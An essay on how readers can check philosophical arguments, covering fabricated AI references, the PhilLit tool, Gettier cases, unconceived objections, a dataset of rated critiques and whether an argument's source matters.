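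Claims about what a philosopher held need a source, and a small mistake can change the argument. For example, Descartes says in the *Meditations* that "I am, I exist" must be true whenever he thinks it. A text might misquote this as "I think, therefore I am", which he wrote elsewhere. The word "therefore" suggests an inference, but philosophers disagree about whether Descartes was inferring that he exists or recognizing it directly.

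Checking a claim that an idea is new requires a search, and a search can always miss something. Even famous ideas turn out to have forerunners. Bertrand Russell published his stopped-clock example in 1948, fifteen years before Gettier's paper, and the Indian philosopher Dharmottara had described similar cases in the eighth century.

It is less clear how to check claims about ordinary usage. Gilbert Ryle wrote in 1949 that people ordinarily call actions "voluntary" or "involuntary" only when someone seems to be at fault. J. L. Austin pointed out that people can make a gift voluntarily. In 1958 Benson Mates argued that since two leading Oxford philosophers disagreed about their own language, philosophers ought to collect evidence of how people speak. Stanley Cavell replied that native speakers don't normally need evidence of what they say.

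Cavell is right about simple cases, but "free" isn't a simple case. Eddy Nahmias and colleagues described a man who robs a bank after a computer has predicted the robbery from the laws of nature and the state of the world before he was born. About three quarters of the people they asked said he acted of his own free will. But when Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe asked in the abstract whether anyone in such a world could be fully responsible for their actions, most people said no. A writer who reports what "we" mean by freedom could be relying on either reaction.

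### Invented and misdescribed references

In July 2026 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted an article that contained fake AI-generated references (Leiter Reports, *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references*, 2026). It appears to be the article on drugs in sport whose references Arandjelović had complained about. The editors and referees presumably did not notice the fake references before publication.

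A language model can produce something that looks like a reference without looking anything up. Researchers have measured how often such references are fake, mostly outside philosophy. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed a reference from each, and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. In 55% of the responses, the model gave a title that matched no paper in four large indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35%. The test was hard because 50 of the passages had originally carried a fake reference, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name.

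The models also misdescribed real papers. When a reference led to a real paper, the journal and year were nearly always right, but the author list was right only about half the time. When the list was wrong, usually the first author was correct and the others were made up. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer about half of the prompts, which seems sensible, but it still invented 21% of the references it gave.

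How often models invent references varies widely from model to model. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of their references in computer science. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten mostly smaller models on science and engineering topics and found rates between 11% and 57%. When at least three models gave the same reference, it was real about 96% of the time.

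Letting models search the web reduces invented references but doesn't eliminate them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined ten systems, most of which could search. Between 3% and 13% of the links they cited were dead and absent from a large web archive, so they had probably never existed. If 3% of links are invented and the mistakes are independent, a text with 30 links has a 60% chance of containing at least one. At 13%, the chance is 98%.

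Rao and colleagues also asked three models questions from 32 fields and counted all the dead links in their answers, including links to pages that had once existed. The share of links that were dead was 11.4% in theology, 11.1% in classical studies and 8.3% in history, compared with 5.4% in business. This suggests that dead links may be more common than average in subjects close to philosophy. When the models could use a program that checks links, fewer than 1% of the links in their final answers were dead.

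Checking a link shows only that the page exists. Rao and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim between 78% and 94% of the time, depending on the system. Someone has to read the page to find the cases where it doesn't support the claim.

Models also often misattribute quotations. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models thousands of quotations and asked who had written them. With reasoning turned off and no web search, the best models were right only about a quarter of the time. Many of the quoted writers were fairly obscure, and the models did better with famous ones, so they would probably do better with Hume.

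Invented references have also got into published work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references and measured the increase in untraceable ones since people began using language models. They estimated that by August 2025, 1.9% of references were invented on SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities, compared with between 0.2% and 0.4% in three scientific collections. The invented references were spread across many papers, with few in each, so a paper containing one may look respectable. In a set of biology preprints, 85% of the untraceable references remained in the published versions.

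Fabricated references are becoming more common, at least in biomedicine. Leiter Reports' *Frequency of fabricated references (probably AI generated) in biomedical papers* (2026) quotes an audit in *The Lancet*, which found that about 1 in 2,828 papers had at least one fake reference in 2023, compared with 1 in 277 in early 2026.

Referees often miss faulty references. In a small survey of researchers by Xu and colleagues, 77% of reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly. Software could do some of the checking, but it has trouble with references in the humanities. An old translation of Kant, for example, may well have no DOI, the permanent identifier of an online paper. A journal's publisher told Retraction Watch (2025) that many references lack one and that simple tools wrongly flag real works.

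Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of references in philosophy. Models released since these tests may do better, but a reader checking one paper can't infer much from an average.

### PhilLit

To deal with this, the philosophers Himmelreich and Meyer built PhilLit, which they introduced in *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* in February 2026. Given a topic, it uses Claude to write an overview of 3,000 to 4,000 words and a bibliography. It takes papers only from academic sources such as PhilPapers and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It then checks each bibliographic detail, such as the year or the page numbers, against databases and deletes whatever it can't confirm, so an entry may lack a volume number but shouldn't contain a made-up one.

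This should prevent most references to papers that don't exist, but it is less clear that it prevents misdescriptions of what real papers argue. PhilLit's *Philosophy Research Skill* file instructs the model to collect abstracts, the opening paragraphs of book reviews, and encyclopedia passages that discuss a work. It doesn't mention reading whole papers. An abstract usually states a paper's conclusion but leaves out most of the argument, and a book review may contain the reviewer's own opinions.

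Himmelreich and Meyer say they don't know how good the reviews are, and they planned two studies to find out. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who tried PhilLit, found that one of its search tools had not worked on his first run and that the model had used other databases instead. The resulting review could have missed important papers without looking any different.

### Philosophy's dependence on original texts

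P. D. Magnus thinks language models are poorly suited to a large part of philosophy. In News For Wombats' *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (2026), he points out that philosophers learn Descartes's position by reading what he wrote, while scientists have much less use for their predecessors' original writings. A model's output reflects its training text as a whole, and models are not designed to preserve exact wording. Magnus concludes that if models wrote philosophy for each other, they would not produce or preserve the historical knowledge that philosophers have now. He allows that there may be a way around the problem, but says this is a guess about the future.

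An ordinary search program already offers part of a solution, since it can find a quotation in a text or show that it isn't there, but someone still has to run the search. One commenter at Daily Nous asked Claude to locate a couplet from an epic poem, and Claude made up book and line numbers even after the commenter supplied a 700-page copy of the right poem. Matthew Braham replied that users should require an exact location for every claim and allow the model to report that it found nothing. Kenny Easwaran recommended using ordinary search to locate a passage and a language model for vaguer requests, such as finding every metaphor about birds.

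A reader who has found the right words still has to work out what they mean. In the same discussion, Braham said that people can check some philosophical claims, such as Kant's claim that his different formulations of the basic principle of morality are equivalent. A reader can test this mostly by thinking, but first has to find out how Kant formulated the principle, and the formulations are hard to interpret outside the book. Magnus is therefore right that a model's paraphrase can't replace the text. Models can still work with original texts, though, since they can open and search them. Magnus's point also has little bearing on philosophy that isn't about anyone's writings.

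### Removing the facts from an argument

People who think that understanding an argument is enough to check it can reply that most of these errors don't affect the argument itself. In 1982 Saul Kripke published an argument, drawn from his reading of Wittgenstein, that no fact about a person settles what they mean by a word. Many scholars think Wittgenstein never made this argument, but philosophers still discuss it and often credit it to an imaginary author named Kripkenstein.

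In the same way, an editor could cut sentences 7, 8 and 9 from the made-up paragraph without weakening its case against free will. The defender can then turn any remaining factual premises into conditions. For example, a philosopher can argue that if relativity is right about distant events, presentism is false, without asserting that relativity is right about them. Logicians call this conditional proof. If a conclusion C follows from a factual premise F together with other premises, then "if F, then C" follows from the other premises alone. A reader who knows no physics can check the philosopher's argument and leave physicists to judge whether relativity is right about distant events.

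Turning the factual premise into a condition works well for the presentism argument, because it isn't obvious that a theory in physics has anything to do with what exists. It works badly for the free-will argument, whose conclusion becomes "if events before our births settle every choice we make, then we never choose freely". That is already the argument's other premise, so the argument now only concludes what it assumes.

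If its claims are turned into conditions, the argument about wrist movements concludes only that the movements were not free if the brain was already preparing them and if "free" means what sentence 4 says. If Schurger and colleagues are right, the first condition may be false, and the argument then shows nothing about the movements. Readers also have to notice that "preparing" is a factual claim before they can turn it into a condition.

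Some arguments depend almost entirely on claims about a text. For example, critics have long accused Descartes of arguing in a circle in the *Meditations*. They say he relies on his clearest perceptions to prove that God exists, and then relies on God to show that he can trust those perceptions. Without the claims about Descartes, the only remaining claim is that such reasoning would be circular, which hardly anyone would deny.

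The reply succeeds against many false attributions and fake references. It also lets readers check some interesting conditional claims just by thinking, if they can judge the remaining premises. But most people read an argument against free will to find out whether they have it, and a conditional conclusion doesn't settle that.

### Quine's doubt about separating facts from meanings

To restate an argument this way, a reader has to separate its factual premises from the rest. The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that anyone can do this cleanly. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), he attacked the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is.

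"No bachelor is married" seems analytic because "bachelor" means the same as "unmarried man". Quine asked what it is for two expressions to mean the same. One possible test is that swapping them never makes a true sentence false. If every creature with a heart also has kidneys, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" pass this test in most sentences, though they clearly don't mean the same. To tell them apart, we need sentences such as "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart". Quine thought we can make sense of "necessarily" here only if we already understand "analytic", so the explanation is circular.

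He also argued that we test our beliefs together instead of one at a time. When an observation conflicts with them, we can choose which belief to give up. We could keep any statement if we changed enough of the others, and no statement, even in logic, is completely safe from revision. For example, physicists after 1900 found good reasons to think that whether two events happen at the same time can depend on how the observer is moving. In 1900 most people would have denied this, and they would probably have said that anyone who believed it didn't understand the words "at the same time".

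Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson defended the analytic-synthetic distinction in 1956. If someone says that a three-year-old understands an advanced theory of logic, we don't believe it, but we know what it would be like if it were true. If someone says that a three-year-old is an adult, we wonder what they mean. People largely agree about how to sort new examples like these, so there must be some difference between the two kinds, even if nobody can define it. A defender of the distinction could also say that physicists changed the meaning of "simultaneous" instead of discovering that an old belief was false.

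Grice and Strawson seem right that there is a difference, and it is enough to make the table's labels useful. But their examples are easy. It isn't clear how to apply sentence 5, that a decision can't set in motion something already under way, if a decision builds up gradually in the brain and has no exact starting time, even though the sentence looks as certain as the claim that no three-year-old is an adult. Whether decisions are like that is partly a question for neuroscience.

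## Looking for the objection nobody has stated

An argument may fail because of something its text never mentions, even after a reader has tested every step, accepted every premise and looked up every quotation. Rereading won't necessarily help, because the text has a finite number of steps and premises, but there is no limit to the objections someone might raise.

This can happen even if the argument is valid. New information can take away a reader's grounds for accepting a premise, though it never makes a valid argument invalid. A neighbor's car in the drive is a good reason to think she is home, until you learn that she left by train. Roderick Chisholm made the general point that evidence may support a claim on its own but stop supporting it when combined with something else we know, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* explains. Philosophers call the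 additional information a defeater.

### Gettier's three pages

In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. He quoted versions of the definition by Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, two of the leading philosophers of the time. His first counterexample goes like this:

1. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket.
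2. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.
3. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket.

Smith's conclusion is true and he has good reason to believe it, but most philosophers say he doesn't know it. Gettier stated the two assumptions his argument needed. One is that people can be justified in believing something false. The other is that if people are justified in believing one claim and correctly deduce another from it, they are justified in believing that one too.

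Ayer and Chisholm presumably understood their definitions, and they could have thought of such a case without learning any new facts. But people who have a true belief and a good reason for it usually do have knowledge, so ordinary examples seem to confirm the definition. In a counterexample, the belief has to be true by luck, which the definition doesn't mention.

Russell's stopped-clock example was already in print, but he had used it only to show that a true belief isn't always knowledge, which nobody doubted. His readers could have noticed that the man looking at the clock also had a good reason for his belief, but hardly anyone seems to have done so before Gettier's paper. However, Julien Dutant has argued that the definition of knowledge as justified true belief was never as widely accepted as textbooks suggest, so perhaps few people had been trying to refute it.

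Harry Frankfurt raised a similar problem in 1969 for the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Suppose Black wants Jones to commit a crime and will take control of Jones's brain if Jones starts to waver. Jones commits the crime for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones couldn't have avoided it, yet he seems responsible. Philosophers still argue about whether the example works, but anyone who relies on the principle now has to deal with it.

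### Russell and the ontological argument

Sometimes readers are sure that an argument is wrong but can't say why. Anselm's ontological argument, from the eleventh century, runs roughly as follows:

1. God is the greatest being that anyone can conceive of.
2. God exists at least in the mind.
3. Something that exists in reality is greater than something that exists only in the mind.
4. If God existed only in the mind, we could therefore conceive of something greater than God, which is impossible.
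5. Therefore, God exists in reality.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* cites Russell's observation that it is easier to be convinced that ontological arguments fail than to say exactly what is wrong with them. It also discusses Kant's attempt to identify the error. Kant objected that the argument wrongly treats existence as a predicate, as if existing were one more quality a thing could have.

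Anselm's contemporary Gaunilo had argued instead that the same reasoning would prove that the greatest conceivable island exists. His reply keeps the pattern of Anselm's argument but changes the subject, as the earlier argument about Paris did. But it doesn't show which line is false, and a defender can deny that the two arguments are alike. Some defenders say that no island could be the greatest conceivable, because another palm tree would always improve it.

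*The Ontological Argument* retells Russell's story of walking along Trinity Lane in Cambridge in 1894, suddenly becoming convinced that the argument was sound, and throwing a tin of tobacco in the air. He later changed his mind. The essay also observes that the argument's critics now outnumber its defenders but are not obviously any wiser. A strong feeling that an argument works, or doesn't, is therefore weak evidence unless the reader has an independent reason to trust that feeling.

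### Fantl on rejecting an argument without finding its flaw

One such reason is already knowing that the conclusion is false. Here is an old trick proof that 2 equals 1, in which *a* and *b* are the same number and not zero:

1. *a*² = *ab*
2. *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*²
3. (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*)
4. *a* + *b* = *b*
5. 2*b* = *b*, so 2 = 1

Line 4 comes from dividing both sides by *a* − *b*, which is zero. Someone who never spots this is still right to reject the proof, because they know that 2 isn't 1.

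Jeremy Fantl argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) that people can do the same with some controversial questions. They can know something even if they can't find anything wrong with an argument against it. If they know it, they also know that the argument is misleading, so they shouldn't let it lower their confidence.

Fantl thinks that a lack of expertise can make it easier to reasonably reject an argument without finding its mistake. People with no training in statistics should expect to miss the mistake in a statistical argument for telepathy, so their failure to find it is only weak evidence that the argument is good. A statistician who can't find the mistake has more reason to worry.

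The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne objected that amateurs' sense of what is obvious hasn't been shaped by the relevant evidence, so if they are right, they may just be lucky. Amateurs may also realize that an expert in their position would have to become less confident, and it seems odd that amateurs should get to keep their opinion because they did less work. Fantl replied that amateurs who know the conclusion is false can assume an expert would find the mistake. People don't need training in ethics, for example, to know that some acts are horribly wrong. He conceded that his principle doesn't help people find out whether they know something, so it doesn't help those who mistakenly think they know the conclusion is false.

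Fantl is clearly right about the proof that 2 equals 1. He is probably also right about some moral conclusions, so a reader can reject an ingenious AI-written defense of cruelty without first finding the flaw. It is less clear that a reader can dismiss the free-will argument this way, because some philosophers who have thought about it for years accept its conclusion. Judging an argument by its conclusion also can't show that the argument is good, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

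### What failing to find a flaw shows

Fantl's point about amateurs follows from a more general one. Failing to find a flaw is good evidence only if the reader would probably have found one had it been there. A reader's false acceptance rate is the share of flawed arguments that the reader, after careful reading, judges to be good. Suppose a share *p* of some group of arguments is flawed, and a reader with a false acceptance rate of *f* accepts all the good ones. The share of accepted arguments that are flawed is then

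*pf* / (*pf* + 1 − *p*)

| False acceptance rate | If half of all the arguments are flawed | If nine in ten are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 47% | 89% |

A reader who accepts every sound argument and only one in ten flawed ones is doing very well. But if nine in ten arguments are flawed, almost half of the ones this reader accepts will be flawed. The reader can't learn either rate from the text of an argument.

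There is some evidence that *p* is high in philosophy. In *Worrisome Skepticism about Philosophy*, Frances reports that over two decades, whenever he showed an argument or thesis to several experts, some of them found a serious weakness that he couldn't answer. Often he found one himself years later. He expects the same to happen to at least 90% of his future arguments if enough experts have time to consider them. He concludes that many philosophers with similar records are either irrational to keep their philosophical beliefs or at fault in some other way.

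This doesn't depend on disagreement. Frances writes that even a philosopher alone on an island would eventually notice major objections to nearly all of their old ideas. To the reply that philosophical objections are too weak to matter, he answers that the arguments for the same views are probably just as weak. But we can't simply put his 90% into the formula, because a serious objection doesn't always refute an argument.

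In *The Problem of Unconceived Objections*, Mizrahi reaches a similar conclusion from history. Past philosophers typically failed to think of serious objections to theories that seemed defensible at the time, so present philosophers are probably failing too. Mizrahi infers that we shouldn't believe today's best philosophical theories on the grounds that they have survived the known objections. His own argument is also philosophical and may face objections he hasn't thought of, but that gives us little reason to be more confident in other philosophical arguments.

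Mizrahi also observes that anticipating objections to a claim is not the same as supporting it. When a paper answers six objections, readers learn only that those six fail, even if they feel that it has dealt with the opposition. An author who wants to seem thorough can choose six weak objections, and a well-meaning author may not have thought of a seventh. In the Counterexample Game, language models stopped finding good counterexamples to definitions that were still faulty.

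### Objections in books the reader hasn't opened

Readers often know that objections exist without knowing what they are. Ballantyne gives the example of Sammy, who believes that free will is compatible with determinism. She read a dozen articles and a couple of books on the subject years ago. In a library she sees dozens of other books on it, some arguing against her view. Ballantyne argues that if she has reason to think she has probably missed a defeater (something that would undermine her belief), she has a reason to doubt her view.

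Critics reply that the number of unread books doesn't show this. Most people have read almost none of the research on smoking and lung disease, but they have no reason to expect the rest to show that smoking is harmless. It matters more whether capable people who have read the books think they refute Sammy's view. Some do, and the same is true for nearly every controversial question in philosophy. Sammy could answer that most philosophers share her opinion and have presumably read more of the books than she has. That is reasonable, but she would then be relying on their testimony instead of her own understanding.

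Ballantyne also worries that a reader's evidence is rarely a fair sample of all the evidence. But a dozen random articles on free will would probably be less useful than a dozen classics picked by specialists from opposing sides. Readers need the best objections, and they usually depend on someone else to select them. When a language model writes both the argument and the objections, the model makes that selection.

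An objection may matter even if the reader can't be blamed for missing it. In a 1973 example, Gilbert Harman imagined a woman who reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. She doesn't know that the authorities have broadcast false denials, which have left everyone around her unsure what to believe. Harman thought she didn't know about the assassination, even though her belief was true and she had a good reason for it. Goldberg, in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, points out that Harman regarded such examples as Gettier cases. On this view, evidence that people don't have can take away their knowledge while leaving their belief justified. A reader might therefore reasonably accept a sound argument and still not know its conclusion, because of a misleading objection that everyone else has heard.

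A reader can't look up an objection that nobody has written down. In "Counterfactual Philosophers" (2014), Ballantyne argued that we may have to give up some philosophical beliefs because some of the people who could have become philosophers but didn't would have found objections that we don't have. Gettier is said to have written up his objection only because colleagues urged him to publish something. If he hadn't, someone else would probably have found it eventually, but until then readers would have had no sign that it was missing.

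### Rating objections

Once someone has stated an objection, the reader only has to judge how good it is. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and three colleagues, rests on the idea that people can assess philosophical arguments more easily than conclusions. For example, people who may never agree on whether utilitarianism is true can still agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is almost irrelevant to someone who defends utilitarianism only for finite cases.

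The dataset, dated September 2025 and posted in July 2026, contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Human raters gave each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
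| Correctness | How much of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether its meaning is clear after some effort |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The critique's strength multiplied by its centrality measures how far it refutes the whole position. If both are 0.5, someone who had been convinced should lose a quarter of their confidence. Raters often disagreed about how to divide the credit between the two scores, so the researchers compare only the product.

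Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, so the dataset largely reflects one person's judgment. To see how far others agreed, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two more rated some of them. Before discussion, each person's ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, on a measure that combines the scores. After seven or eight hours of meetings and some written discussion, the differences fell to about 0.06 or 0.07. The raters were told not to change a score just because others disagreed, but people who talk for that long may still influence each other.

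Most of the large disagreements came from reading a text differently or expecting different amounts of detail, and the raters settled nearly all of them. They even came to agree closely about the strength of one critique while disagreeing about whether its conclusion was right. This is good evidence for the researchers' main idea, although it comes from a small group who may think alike.

One remaining disagreement was about a critique of a text claiming that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and suggests that it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. It depends on an intuition that the raters didn't find equally compelling.

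The researchers also asked language models to rate the critiques. A model that put two critiques of the same text in the wrong order received a penalty equal to the difference between Cooper's scores for them. GPT-5 had the lowest average penalty, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Guessing gets about half of the pairs wrong, so GPT-5 got slightly less than a quarter wrong, if pairs are weighted by the gap between Cooper's scores. Some of this success may have come from recognizing styles, since the model-written critiques were disproportionately weak and the long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong.

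Letting models reason for longer made little difference. It improved Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.090 to 0.086 but worsened Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes were small compared with the uncertainty. The researchers suspect that models learn this kind of reasoning mostly from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. They tested models from 2025 and earlier, and today's are much stronger.

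### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold, following Hume, that no claim about what ought to happen follows from claims about what is the case. One text in the dataset tries to refute this with an argument about characters from P. G. Wodehouse:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

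The argument is valid, and both premises look like ordinary statements of fact. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Two of the three human raters gave this critique 0 overall, and the third gave it 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

Opus gave a long, fluent explanation of its rating. It acknowledged that the first premise describes a belief, but wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy.

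The word "ought" appears in the first premise only as part of what Aunt Dahlia believes. We can report that a man believes there are ghosts in his attic without saying that there are any. In the same way, the first premise could be true even if Aunt Dahlia were wrong about Bertie, or if nothing were morally right or wrong. Without the second premise, nothing follows about what Bertie ought to do.

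A better critique in the dataset attacks the second premise. The argument works only if this premise implies that if Aunt Dahlia believes someone ought to do something, that person ought to do it. That is a moral claim, or at least much closer to one. The human raters scored this critique between 0.95 and 1.

Opus had mentioned the fact that defeats the first critique, but still treated the argument as an example of a familiar mistake. People can easily do the same. Most readers who know about Hume's principle will suspect a trick, just as Russell suspected one in the ontological argument, and the first critique gives a plausible account of the trick. The critique is also right that the argument fails to refute Hume. A reader who wants an explanation may accept this one and stop looking.

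### Recognizing good philosophy and producing it

A plan for improving AI is based on Bentham's Bulldog's claim that people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, whatever their conclusions. The best systems would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. This works only while the graders can recognize work better than their own, and Bentham's Bulldog allows that they might eventually lose this ability.

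Gettier's paper illustrates the claim well. His objection was hard to think of, but most readers can see its force within minutes. Judging an objection can also go wrong, as the Aunt Dahlia example shows, but it still seems much easier than inventing one.

A reader who judges an argument to be sound is judging that no objection to it succeeds, and the main way to find out is to look for objections. Similarly, a completed sudoku is easy to check, but showing that the puzzle has no other solution requires a search. Readers who are bad at producing objections will therefore be bad at recognizing sound arguments, even if they quickly see the point of objections that others have found.

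A philosopher in 1960 could recognize that Ayer's book on knowledge was very good philosophy without seeing that its definition of knowledge was open to Gettier's objection. The AI graders in the plan could likewise give an argument high marks because they couldn't think of the objection it left out. A later generation might think of that objection, but only if someone asked it to reread the earlier work.

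## Whether it matters who or what produced the argument

A reader may look hard for objections to an argument, find none, and then learn that a language model wrote it. According to the source-irrelevance claim, this should not change the reader's assessment of the argument, because someone who understands an argument already has everything relevant to whether it is good.

### The genetic fallacy and blind review

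The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure during a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream is no reason to accept or reject the ring structure. Judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it is called the genetic fallacy. The post *How to use AI effectively to do philosophy* similarly says that people who reject an argument because an AI generated it commit an ad hominem fallacy, which means attacking the speaker instead of the argument.

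The charge is fair against someone who concludes that an argument is unsound just because Claude wrote it. It isn't fair against someone who says, "I can't find anything wrong with this, but I often miss the flaws in Claude's arguments, so I'm only fairly confident." That person is saying how far they trust their own verdict, not that the argument is bad.

A better defense of the source-irrelevance claim is that an author's identity might be a rough guide to an argument's quality that stops being useful once someone has read the argument. Similarly, an insurer charges a nineteen-year-old driver more because nineteen-year-olds have more accidents, but if it could watch every journey the driver was going to make, it would learn nothing more from the driver's age. This defense assumes that reading an argument shows how good it is as plainly as watching a journey shows whether there was a crash.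 However, readers can misjudge an argument they have read.

Many philosophy journals hide authors' names from referees. This makes sense even if a famous name is some evidence of quality, because referees could easily give it too much weight, or react to an author's sex or university instead. Matthew Braham described a milder version of this problem at Daily Nous. After marking 49 short exam answers, he noticed that he had been lenient with neat handwriting and harsh with scrawls. An examiner can sensibly ask for typed answers while accepting that something outside an answer could be evidence about it.

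Blind review also makes it hard to treat AI-written papers differently. In the same discussion, Eli Alshanetsky agreed that an expert's choice of words is valuable but objected to making human authorship a condition of publication. An editor can prove plagiarism by finding the original, but nobody can trace AI text this way. Alshanetsky expects that journals would have to rely on authors' promises and referees' hunches, and that nobody could then even pretend peer review was anonymous. A commenter on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) was already collecting papers for a special issue on what editors should do about such submissions and how readers should feel about them.

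### Proofs that don't depend on trust

Mathematicians have a clearer version of the idea that an argument should not depend on its author. In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) tried to explain why they accept some very long proofs with gaps but reject probabilistic proofs, which look more reliable.

The evidence comes from the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is prime. A computer picks a smaller number at random and does a quick calculation with it. A prime always passes. A number that isn't prime passes with at most a quarter of the smaller numbers, so its chance of passing twenty random trials is at most (1/4)²⁰, less than one in a trillion. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups ran to around 10,000 pages and almost certainly contained some invalid steps. Yet mathematicians count the classification as a theorem and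 don't count passing twenty trials as a proof that a number is prime.

Suppose the author publishes the twenty numbers. A reader can repeat every calculation and confirm the results. But a large number that isn't prime may pass the test with many smaller numbers, and a dishonest author could have listed twenty of those. The list is good evidence only if the author picked the numbers at random, and a reader can't tell that from the list. With an ordinary proof, an expert can become convinced just by considering the steps, even if they think the author is a fool or a liar. Easwaran calls such a proof transferable.

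This is useful because mathematicians can learn from colleagues without first working out how reliable they are. According to a friend of Easwaran's, one great logician made a series of conjectures that all turned out to be false but led other people to prove interesting things. It would be a mistake either to believe whatever this logician conjectures or to ignore it.

Jackson (2009) rejects the distinction in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, arguing that on any suitable definition, arguments from random trials are transferable too. A reader could, for example, run the test again with fresh random numbers. Easwaran had considered this and thought that the reader would then have new evidence, not the author's proof. Fallis, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, doubts that the benefits of transferability explain why mathematicians completely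 reject evidence from random trials.

Easwaran thinks some philosophy is transferable, such as Gettier's paper. Readers who share Gettier's verdicts about the cases will come to believe that knowledge isn't justified true belief, whatever they think of Gettier. A paper reporting how hundreds of people responded to the same cases isn't transferable, because its readers have to trust that the researchers ran the study as described. He also excludes the parts of philosophy papers that depend on historical references.

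Readers can't tell from a paper whether the objections it answers were the best ones available. The argument itself may also have been selected. Someone could ask a language model for fifty arguments against free will and publish the one that test readers found hardest to resist. Its text would be the same if the model had produced no others. Selecting an argument this way can't make a sound argument unsound, but it does make it more likely that a reader was convinced by something other than the argument's soundness.

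Experts can also be convinced by a bad argument. Easwaran mentions the early nineteenth century, when the whole mathematical community arguably accepted faulty steps in the theory behind calculus. He values transferability partly because it keeps arguments in public, where people can catch such mistakes later. The contradiction in Gödel's ontological argument eventually came to light this way. Readers of a transferable argument don't have to assume that its author is reliable, but the author's reliability may still affect how often convinced readers are right.

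### Burge on speakers, clocks and computers

Tyler Burge, whose view of memory came up in connection with long proofs, gave trust a larger role than most rationalists would. In 1993 he proposed an Acceptance Principle, on which people are entitled to believe what someone tells them, if they understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. They don't first need evidence that speakers are usually right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* sets out his reasoning in three steps:

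1. Speech and writing are signs of thought.
2. Thought is a sign of a rational source.
3. Rational sources can be relied on to present the truth.

Most people who know Pythagoras's theorem learned it from a teacher and couldn't prove it. Burge also argued that these people can know the theorem a priori if a mathematician does. He thought testimony could pass knowledge between people much as memory preserves it over time.

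Burge later gave up this view. Begby's review of *Cognition through Understanding*, Burge's 2013 collection, quotes him calling it "clearly counter-intuitive" and saying that he had gone along with it because he couldn't find the mistake. He decided that the mistake was to underestimate the role of the act of communication. A student who believes the theorem because a teacher stated it relies partly on the fact that the teacher stated it, which the student knows only through the senses. Graham (2018) notes in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* that Burge had abandoned the view by 2011 but still held that people don't need independent proof that speakers are reliable.

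It isn't obvious that the Acceptance Principle covers language models. Malmgren (2013) explains in *A Priori Testimony Revisited* that Burge's hearer relies on the rationality of the source as well as on their own understanding. In *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory*, Burge (1997) considered a clock. People can read the time from it, but it doesn't assert anything, so they need some other reason to trust it, such as its past accuracy. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, treats AI text like the clock. According to the post, people should stand behind what they publish as what they believe to be true and good, and they can't do that with surprising AI text they haven't investigated.

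In a 1998 paper on computer proofs, Burge gave some computers more credit than clocks, and Duede and Davey develop his view. Appel and Haken's program for the four-color theorem went through the cases as its authors would have, only faster, so relying on it was like relying on memory or notes. Nobody can describe a language model's steps to an answer in those terms. If the model's output is just the claim that a theorem is true, its past record may be a good reason to believe the claim, but Duede and Davey don't think this gives anyone a priori knowledge. They think a proof checker can solve the problem, because people understand what the checker does even if they have no idea how the model found the proof.

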